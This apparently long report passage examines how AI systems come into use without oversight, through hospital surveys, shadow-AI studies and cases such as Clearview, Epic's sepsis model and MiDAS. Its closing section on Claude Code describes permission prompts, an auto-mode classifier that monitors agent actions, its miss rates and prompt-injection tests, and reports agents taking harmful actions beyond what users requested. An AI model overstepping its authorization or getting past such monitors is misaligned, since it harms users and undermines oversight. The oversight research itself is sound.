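### How wealth could create the link between building and testing

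Nong's finding that builders test more would support the strong claim only if building itself leads to testing. But a wealthy hospital can afford data scientists who build models and can also afford to have models tested. The link could then appear even if building made no difference. The invented figures below describe 1,000 hospitals, half of them wealthy and half poor:

| | Built some models | Bought every model |
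|---|---|---|
| Wealthy hospitals | 320 of 400 tested (80%) | 80 of 100 tested (80%) |
| Poor hospitals | 40 of 100 tested (40%) | 160 of 400 tested (40%) |
| All hospitals | 360 of 500 tested (72%) | 240 of 500 tested (48%) |

Among wealthy hospitals, those that build their own AI test it as often as those that buy it, and the same is true among poor hospitals. When the two groups are combined, builders test more often, by 72% to 48%. This difference is entirely due to *confounding* by wealth, since wealthy hospitals test more often and most builders are wealthy, while most buyers are poor.

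In real hospitals, as in this example, the same advantages predict both building models and testing them, so they could confound the relationship between the two. Richwine and colleagues studied which hospitals using predictive AI built their own models. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. Hospitals with operating margins in the top fifth were 15 percentage points more likely to build their own than the rest, and members of hospital systems were 43 points more likely than independents. In Nong's results, high margins and system membership were also associated with more testing.

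A regression with testing as the outcome could narrow the question, but the later studies of these surveys did not run one. Everson and colleagues estimated which hospitals adopted generative AI. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, estimated which hospitals adopted machine learning, and Richwine and colleagues added estimates of where the tools came from. Chang and colleagues compared testing rates between types of hospital without adjusting for other differences.

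Even a good regression could not adjust for every relevant difference between hospitals. The survey and hospitals' accounts record margins, size and system membership, but not whether a hospital employs statisticians or has a chief medical officer who worries about bias. Adjusting for skill would also hide part of the effect of building a model if hospitals acquire that skill by building one. Duke, for example, set up a permanent review program after building Sepsis Watch. If the experience of building the system led to the program, comparing Duke only with equally skilled hospitals would leave out some of that effect.

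Following the same hospitals over time to see whether their testing changed after they began or stopped building models would be more convincing. Huang and colleagues had 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so nearly 1,500 must have answered in both 2023 and 2024. Permanent differences between rich and poor hospitals would no longer distort the comparison, though a hospital's margins and staff could still change in the same year.

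### Why the survey cannot show which models went untested

The second obstacle is that the 2023 and 2024 surveys did not link who developed a model to whether the hospital had evaluated it. Hospitals reported who had developed their models and could select several sources. They separately reported what share of all their models they had evaluated, from "all" to "none".

A hospital might have six models of its own and four from its records vendor, and test all of its own but none of the vendor's. It will answer that it tested "most" of its models, and researchers will count it as a hospital that uses vendor models and tests consistently, even though it tested none of the vendor's. A hospital with four models of its own and six from the vendor would have to answer "some" if it followed the same practice, so the survey would show a difference in testing between two hospitals that choose which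 models to test in the same way.

Many hospitals used models from more than one source. Fierce Healthcare reports that 26% of hospitals using models in 2023 had models from all three sources, while 24% had models only from their records vendor. For that 24%, the answers about testing describe vendor models. But hospitals that depend entirely on their records vendor probably differ from others in size and finances, which could confound comparisons between them.

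A model's source is not quite the same as its entry route. A hospital may have acquired the records vendor's model in a competitive purchase of the whole records system, or the vendor may have switched it on in an update five years later. These routes involve very different checks, but the survey records both as "our EHR developer" (electronic health record). Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect how people filled in the survey, but if hospitals really became less sure, that is itself a problem for oversight.

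The testing question also counts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A system with thirty hospitals could test a model once, on patients from its main campus, and all thirty could report a local evaluation. For a rural hospital in the system whose patients differ from those at the main campus, that test may be little better than the vendor's. The survey doesn't record whether the model was tested before it went into use, or whether a bad result led anyone to change it.

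Non-response is a smaller concern. Between 51% and 58% of hospitals answered each year, and Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. All the studies of the 2024 and 2025 data gave more weight to responses from underrepresented kinds of hospitals. This corrects for size and location, but not for the possibility that hospitals with neglected AI were less willing to answer questions about it.

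The simplest improvement would be to ask hospitals about testing separately for each source of model. Researchers could then compare built and bought models within one hospital. This would be close to the ideal test of the strong claim, because wealth, leadership and policy would be the same for both.

### How many employees use unapproved AI

The person who completes a hospital's survey can report only the models they know about, so the answers describe what happens after a reviewer sees a system. To learn how many systems reviewers never see, researchers have to ask the people who use those systems.

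The largest academic study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which the University of Melbourne carried out with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries completed its online survey between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The workplace questions went only to people with jobs, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

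Of these employees, 58% said they deliberately used AI at work at least every few months. Among those who used AI, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools that their employer provided and 18% paid for public tools themselves. People could choose several answers, and at least 12% must have used both free tools and an employer's, so having an approved tool does not always stop people from using a free public one.

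A free tool isn't necessarily unapproved, since an employer may allow staff to use the public version of ChatGPT. The study comes closer to measuring shadow AI with a question about breaking rules. Among employees who used AI, 44% had used it in ways that went against their organization's policies or guidelines, 13% rarely and 31% sometimes or more often. About half had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public tool. But an employee can also break the rules with an approved tool, for example by entering patient data into a chatbot that the employer provided for other work.

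Only about two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 19% didn't know whether it had one. Among AI users, 56% had used a tool at work without knowing whether this was allowed. Some of their employers had probably not decided whether to allow the tools.

Employees in organizations with stricter policies reported more rule-breaking. The study found inappropriate use among 67% of those whose organization had banned generative AI and 56% of those with a policy to guide its use, against 33% of those with no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may be ineffective and that a policy alone doesn't guarantee compliance. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence. Employees without a policy have fewer rules to break, and a ban turns previously acceptable use into a violation. Some employers may also have banned generative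 AI because staff were already uploading confidential files. The figures do show that many people keep using it after a ban, so written policy can't be relied on to secure oversight.

Official statistics are less helpful for identifying unapproved AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which covers whether workers use AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, but not whether their employer supplied or approved it. The survey also misses AI that works in the background without workers noticing, as many embedded features do. Gillespie and colleagues likewise limited their question to intentional use. Employee surveys can reveal tools that management doesn't know about, but they are a poor way to find AI that employees haven't noticed either.

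The European study compared workers' answers with the share of businesses using AI, which was measured separately, across 303 combinations of industry and country. The correlation was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that workers and businesses agree about where AI is common, but not necessarily about how much it is used, because the correlation would be just as high if workers had reported twice as much use everywhere.

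### Why the estimates vary so much

A widely quoted figure for shadow AI comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Fortune (2025) describes it, workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. These are percentages of companies, so a company may count even if few of its staff use personal accounts. If each worker had a 5% chance of using one, independently of the others, a company with 100 workers would have a 99.4% chance of employing at least one who did.

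Vendors have produced many other estimates, which can differ widely. A 2026 survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, found that between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the control of their IT department, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Another 2026 survey, by the online résumé service Resume Now, found that 76% of employees had discovered AI tools on their own and used them for work, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

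Definitions account for much of the gap. The IT department may know about and accept a tool that an employee found. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many had no company tool to use instead. The samples also differ. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time staff at organizations with at least 1,000 workers, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Large organizations are more likely to have an IT department that supplies and manages AI. Resume Now surveyed 1,020 people through an online polling service, and people who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with new software than their colleagues.

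The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. Gillespie and colleagues' 44% is a share of employees who used AI, which leaves out the 27% who never did. As a share of all employees, it is about 32% (0.73 × 0.44). Counting only people who broke the rules sometimes or more often lowers that to about 23% (0.73 × 0.31). All three numbers are accurate measures of rule-breaking with AI if they are properly labelled.

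Commercial interest affects which numbers people hear and what they call them. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) cites the 44% as a sign of "a significant prevalence of shadow AI", although the question was about breaking policies with any tool. The same document ends with a list of KPMG's services, including automated discovery of AI tools. Lenovo, which sells devices, recommends in its report standardizing how staff reach AI across their devices. These interests don't make the numbers false, but a company that sells a remedy has little reason to define the problem narrowly.

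The estimates could also be too low, because employees may not answer honestly. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still warn that people may underreport behaviour that looks bad, and 61% of AI users said they had avoided revealing their use at work. Software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers, such as the detector Canale and Soulis built, doesn't rely on employees to report their own use.

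### Unapproved use and unchecked use

Employees who use unapproved AI tools may still check the output, although surveys of shadow AI often equate unapproved use with careless use. An analyst who pastes a spreadsheet into a personal chatbot account may verify every figure in the answer before using it, even though the organization does not oversee the tool and may have lost control of the data. Output from approved tools can also go unchecked, as when a doctor signs an unread draft from a transcriber that the hospital has reviewed and approved.

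Gillespie and colleagues also asked about careless use. Among employees who used AI, 66% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, and 42% did so sometimes or more often. Over half had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The questions covered every AI tool a person used at work, whoever supplied it, so the answers can't show whether people check a free chatbot more or less carefully than an employer's. People might check an approved tool less carefully because they assume someone tested it, or more carefully because they received better instructions for using it.

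The study gives one good reason to treat the two problems separately. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Yet trained employees were also more likely to say they critically evaluated AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Apparently, people who are more likely to misuse AI can also be more likely to check its output carefully. An employer that judged its staff only by whether they followed the rules could therefore misjudge some of its most careful users.

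Governance practices may encourage employees to check AI output a little more. In a statistical model of employees whose organizations used AI, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical evaluation, with a coefficient of 0.41. Governance practices, such as monitoring and clear accountability, had a coefficient of 0.11. Trust in AI had a coefficient of −0.24, so people who trusted it more examined it less. This suggests that an approval process could weaken individual checking if staff take approval as a reason to trust the output. The data are employees' reports about themselves and their employers at one point in time.

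## Documented cases of missing oversight

Investigations sometimes show how a particular AI system came into use without a particular check, because regulators, courts and journalists obtain internal documents and compare them with what the organization said at the time. Surveys can estimate how many people use AI without approval, but they rarely provide this detail. For understanding entry routes, the records of an investigation are most useful when they show whether the missing check would have happened if the same system had arrived another way.

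### Police officers' free trials of Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells facial recognition software to the police. An officer uploads a photograph, and the software looks for similar faces among billions of images the company copied from websites without permission. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any officer could start a free trial without asking a superior. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days, and the company told users by email to "run wild". Clearview hoped that officers who liked the software would persuade their departments to pay for it.

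Data that a source gave BuzzFeed News showed that people at 1,803 US public agencies ran almost 340,000 searches from 2018 to February 2020. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that staff had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer. Officials at 34 agencies had found employees using it without approval, and 69 agencies denied any use before discovering they were wrong. If all 69 are among the 337, about one in five agencies that confirmed use did not know about it when first asked. Some of the 210 denials may therefore be mistaken too.

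A few officers in Chula Vista, California, signed up for Clearview's facial recognition software on their own and used it to investigate threats against schools. A search of the department revealed this after a police captain had told reporters, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own." An officer in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial. Officers in Alameda, California, kept using Clearview after the city's elected leaders banned facial recognition. Some agencies responded to the reporters' questions by banning the software or blocking its website. After March 2020, Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for trials.

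The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, is a better test of the strong claim because it began using Clearview's facial recognition software by two routes at about the same time. In October 2019 the RCMP bought two licences for its centre on child exploitation, and its members also opened 17 free trial accounts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) concluded that nobody had assessed whether the software complied with privacy law before using any of the 19 accounts. Federal policy required a privacy impact assessment, but the RCMP mentioned these assessments only in its IT manuals and let local supervisors decide whether to do one. The report did not suggest that anyone with a trial account had broken an internal rule.

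On 29 January 2020 the RCMP told the commissioner's office that it had not used Clearview. Its privacy staff had asked the force's technical experts, none of whom knew that it had. The RCMP corrected the statement only after news broke in February that someone had stolen Clearview's client list. It then reported 78 uses, while Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP explained that one "use" could include several searches for the same person, but the commissioner's office did not accept that this accounted for the difference and treated about 85% of the searches as unexplained.

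If the strong claim were correct, the paid accounts should have received more scrutiny than the free ones, but neither got an assessment. The child exploitation centre did have a written procedure telling staff to treat matches as leads, not confirmed identities. But two licences are a small purchase, and the RCMP's *Audit of Emerging Investigative Technologies* (2023) found that the force used cost as its threshold for risk and that low-value contracts did not reach procurement reviewers at headquarters. Both routes in the Clearview case therefore probably had few checkpoints, so the case offers little evidence about how much scrutiny a tender would have brought.

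Clearview left Canada in July 2020, and the following year the RCMP set up a National Technology Onboarding Program to review new investigative tools. An early test of the program was Babel X, a service that searches social media, the dark web and commercial databases, including phone location data. The RCMP had chosen Babel X through a formal procurement process in 2020 and rolled it out in December 2021, but the program did not finish its review until after March 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of the RCMP's collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024) found that the review had not fully assessed every service in the contract, and that the reviewers' evidence often contradicted their conclusions. The RCMP refused to suspend data collection from sources that require a login pending a thorough review. Formal procurement and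 the new program had ensured that reviewers saw the system, but their review was still poor.

### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

On 23 February 2012, New Orleans mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave the city free use of Palantir's software. According to Ali Winston's investigation, published by Type Investigations and The Verge (2018), the police used it to find people connected to shooters or their victims. An analyst combined police files, such as records of street interviews and gang membership, with social media posts to produce a list of about 3,900 people whom the city considered most likely to be involved in gun violence.

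Police forces can pay millions of dollars a year for Palantir's software, so a purchase like this would normally have gone through public procurement. The agreement did not, because the company offered the software as philanthropy and the mayor had the power to accept it. The council's president and the chair of its criminal justice committee told reporters they had never heard of the agreement, although the city had extended it three times.

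The main effect of the gift was to keep the software out of councillors' sight. A purchase would have appeared in a budget, where they could have seen it and asked questions. It might not have given them much more control, because the council had no power to approve or reject police contracts, whether or not the city paid.

Two University of Cincinnati researchers who evaluated the anti-violence program that used the list did not know that the city was making predictions, even though they had helped design a gang database that fed into the software. They found that homicides fell across the city after the program began, but found no corresponding statistically significant decline in the neighbourhoods it targeted. One recorded objection came from the vendor, Palantir. When a police analyst asked in 2016 about giving individuals a numerical risk score, a civil liberties engineer at the company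 replied that he had "serious concerns".

Two weeks after the investigation appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement. According to Type Investigations, a man challenged his racketeering conviction because prosecutors had not disclosed any evidence from Palantir. The district attorney's spokesman said the software had played no role in the case.

In December 2020 the New Orleans City Council banned predictive policing and facial recognition. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that an earlier draft would have required approval and regular reporting for every part of the city's surveillance system, but the final version left this out. The city therefore had no general process for reviewing new technologies. In 2022 it partly lifted the facial recognition ban, allowing police to use the technology to investigate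 39 violent crimes with a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

That same year a nonprofit called Project NOLA, founded by a former police officer, added live facial recognition to its network of cameras on private property. The system alerted officers through a phone app when it spotted someone on a watch list. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports that police had used information from the network for at least two years before they paused the alerts in April 2025. The police superintendent said she had decided that the arrangement might violate the city's ordinance. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) adds that the nonprofit still sends the police unsolicited tips.

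This sequence suggests that the route by which the technology arrived explains the missing oversight better than written policy does. The city had passed a law about the technology, but an outside organization supplied it without a purchase. The police wanted these tools, though, and might have found a way to get them even if the council had also regulated gifts.

### A sepsis model inside records software

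The records vendor Epic developed a model that warns clinicians about sepsis. Classen, Longhurst and Thomas argue in *Bending the patient safety curve* (2023) that hundreds of hospitals adopted the model because it came with Epic's records package, even though nobody had published a critical evaluation. A hospital that already had the software could use the model without choosing a new vendor. The missing check was a local, or at least independent, evaluation before clinicians began to rely on the alerts.

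In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The model's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is another name for the AUC that Urbanside's radiology managers relied on at first.

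The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, as a summary by the NHLBI, a US government health institute, confirms. It still sent alerts for 18% of patients, which is about 6,900 stays. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so roughly seven in eight alerts were false. The model also did not often help with patients whom doctors had overlooked. Cases that it caught and that had not received antibiotics in time made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

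Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its onset differently, using billing codes. A hospital's purchasing staff would have struggled to spot this difference from a headline figure.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good). This range is a better argument for local evaluation than the Michigan figure alone, because a hospital could not have known how well the model would perform there without testing it. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) use the model as their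 example of how an evaluation on one population can wrongly suggest that a model will work for another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It still produced many false alerts, and its performance varied enough between institutions that the researchers urged each hospital to test it locally.

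Duke's team, by contrast, ran Sepsis Watch silently on live data before any nurse saw an alert. Bundling Epic's model with hospitals' software clearly let one untested model reach hundreds of hospitals, so a single weakness affected all of them. But the case does not prove that hospitals neglected the model because it came with their software. Some may have tested it without publishing the results, and in later surveys most hospitals with predictive models said they had tested at least some of them. A hospital that bought a sepsis model separately could also have trusted the vendor's figures.

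### Court orders that staff drafted with chatbots

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings because of serious errors. In a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion containing quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the mistakes and told the courts.

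The judges first explained the errors publicly in October, when Senator Chuck Grassley released their written replies to his questions. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals had told staff that this was prohibited, but he had not yet put the policy in writing. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Neither tool required a purchase or technical help from the court.

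Judges' chambers usually check the citations and review a draft before publishing it, but both judges wrote that their drafts had gone out before this review was complete. The way the tools entered the chambers therefore explains why nobody had evaluated them for legal work, but not why the errors reached the public. An approved chatbot could have invented the same quotations, and an ordinary review would probably have caught them whichever tool the staff had used.

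The reforms mainly changed how drafts are reviewed. Neals put his ban in writing and set up a multi-level review process. Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft and wants printed copies of all cited cases attached to it. The review steps don't depend on anyone admitting that they used AI, so they can work even when no one knows how it entered the work. The ban does depend on staff following it, and the intern had already disregarded a verbal one.

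### AI scribes that vendors offered directly to doctors

In England, vendors offered AI scribes directly to the people who would use them. In April 2025 NHS England, which then ran the country's public health service, issued guidance for organizations adopting the tools. It called for a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment, and warned that software that summarizes consultations is likely to count as a medical device. These checks applied however a scribe was acquired, but a doctor could start using one before anyone responsible for the checks knew about it.

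By June, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, was warning NHS organizations that scribes that did not meet the standards were in wide use. In his letter, which Sky News reported, he said that many of the vendors approaching NHS organizations directly had not complied with basic governance rules, and he warned of risks to patient safety and of data breaches. The letter establishes that noncompliant scribes were in use, but Price-Forbes did not say in it how many doctors used them or whether any patient had come to harm.

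In January 2026 NHS England published a register of AI scribe vendors that had certified their own compliance. A doctor who receives a sales call can easily check the register first, but the organization that uses a scribe still has to do its own safety assessment. Ontario's purchasing agency, by contrast, tested the scribes itself.

### MiDAS, a formal purchase without human review

An automated system can go without oversight even when a government buys it openly for decisions with serious consequences. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent about $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private contractors built. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the software to accuse people of fraud and issue final determinations without any employee looking at the case.

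Court records in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit by some of the people MiDAS accused, describe how the software worked. It compared a person's unemployment claim with information from employers and other sources. Some of its rules were crude. For instance, it could spread earnings evenly over three months, which made it look as if a person had been paid in weeks when they had no work. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software treated this as fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

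The agency later reviewed its fraud determinations from this period and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement was clearly not enough to make a determination reliable. It also may not explain the lower error rate, because the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start.

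Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals, lawsuits and the press. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud determinations in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

Of the four rival explanations, resources and policy fit MiDAS better than stakes and vendor secrecy. The stakes were very high, so the idea that organizations look harder at dangerous systems fails here about as badly as the strong claim does. Vendor secrecy was not the main problem, because the agency could see how many of its determinations failed on appeal. The agency had plenty of money for software, but it had cut staff and expected automation to do their work. Removing people from the process was also a deliberate policy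 choice.

Incentives may explain more than any of these. Penalties brought in money, part of which funded the agency's administration, while the harm from false accusations fell on people who had lost their jobs. Those in charge of the system had little reason to look for errors, and the people best placed to notice them had no authority over it. Rasmussen's model fits this case fairly well, but drift does not, because the determinations were automatic from launch.

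MiDAS shows that a formal purchase does not guarantee oversight. Reviewers were almost certain to see the system, but no one with authority tested its accusations properly or kept counting its mistakes. Because it is a single case, it does not refute the claim that formal routes usually lead to more oversight.

### What cases can and cannot prove

A well-documented case can prove that a mechanism exists. The RCMP investigation showed that a national police force could use facial recognition without its own technical experts knowing. Cases can also rule out simple explanations. Alameda's officers kept searching after a ban, so a missing rule cannot explain why nobody stopped them.

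Documented cases cannot show how often oversight fails, because the public usually learns about a system only after something has gone wrong. Researchers call this *selection bias*: the examples people can study differ systematically from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 systems enter organizations through free trials and 1,000 through tenders, and that 300 in each group get no oversight. If journalists uncover 10% of the systems without oversight that came from trials and 2% of those that came from tenders, the public will know of 30 cases from trials and six from tenders. Systems from trials will then seem five times as likely to lack oversight, even though the rates are identical.

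The bias could also run the other way, because a tender leaves contracts and budgets that reporters can request, and people whom MiDAS accused received a notice they could appeal. A doctor's private use of a scribe may leave no public record. In the two court cases, the lawyers on the losing side had every reason to read the citations closely, but a chatbot's mistake in an internal memo might never be checked that carefully. The number of known cases on each route therefore depends partly on who has a reason to look and what they can find.

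Cases of successful oversight are even harder to find. If a manager hears about a free trial, tests the software and tells staff to delete it, there is usually no scandal to investigate. Comparing only failures also makes it easy to mistake a common feature for a cause. Organizations may have adopted many neglected systems without a tender because they adopt most systems that way.

The Clearview data avoid part of this problem because they came from a list of searches, which included agencies where nothing had gone publicly wrong. But they cover only one vendor, whose marketing was unusually aggressive, and most agencies did not answer the reporters' questions. A stronger study would list every AI system in a group of organizations, including tools found through network logs, and record how each arrived and whether anyone tested and monitored it. It would cover successes and unnoticed failures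 as well as the cases that made the news.

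## Usage data and experiments on AI agents

Investigators usually learn how people supervised an AI system only after it has caused trouble. AI agents provide more evidence, because the software can log which actions users allowed, refused or interrupted even when nothing goes wrong. But people have less time to step in. A doctor can read an AI scribe's draft before signing it, while an agent can delete files or publish confidential data before anyone has checked the action. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt before they act, and a user can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

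Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Because Anthropic sells the agent, it has unusually good data and a financial interest in the results.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

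Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with this interpretation but don't prove it, because only some interruptions are corrections. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake (32%), but users also stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%).

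The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have trusted Claude Code from the start, and the trend would then partly reflect who kept using it rather than changes in users' habits.

Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but one of Anthropic's examples was finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Some customers may also review finished work in ways Anthropic can't see.

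According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

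Neither percentage measures attention directly. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts. A user who rejects a plan may have changed their mind rather than spotted a danger. Researchers have to show people a dangerous command to find out whether they read the prompts.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with the dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

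Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that judges each potentially risky action before it happens. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well late in a session.

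Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the reviewers and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode stopped alone, so reviewers this inattentive add almost nothing to an automated check.

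Developers at work may be more attentive than the testers, who used an environment the vendor had set up for the study. The testers had no code to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing there mattered. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a developer would catch a command that threatened a real project. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because the setting stayed the same throughout. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

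Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the comparison to favor auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, which makes the product more useful. A fair test would also measure how often a check blocks commands it should allow, since a check that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100%.

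*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post by Anthropic's engineers, reports some of the classifier's error rates. In a test of an earlier version on 10,000 actions from employees' work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the work's history. The engineers wrote that for a person who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

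Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though it has limits. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would make its rate of harm look lower.

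Outside testers examined how well auto mode resists prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions and that had worried Rehberger. None of their attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

### Harmful drift or a better use of attention

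Clicking "approve" without reading is clearly procedural drift. Switching the prompts off is a decision, but a single employee makes it and the employer may never hear of it. Willison published an interview in which a member of the Claude Code team recalled reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" at first and often refusing. As the models improved, the team delegated far more of the work. This change could reflect complacency or a sound response to a better tool.

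In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the effect of AI agents on human oversight is mostly harmful. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces information faster than anyone can read it. The more the agent does, the less its users practice the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Bad approvals can also make later models worse if developers train on them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about older kinds of automation.

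Reviewers have limited attention, and checking routine commands leaves less of it for the ones that matter. In a simulation with no human subjects, Turan (2026), *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled a reviewer who tires and found that asking the reviewer about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about roughly two-thirds of all actions.

People may also supervise agents in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. This division fits the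 high rejection rate for plans. A user who corrects the plan can prevent many bad steps at once, if the agent then follows it.

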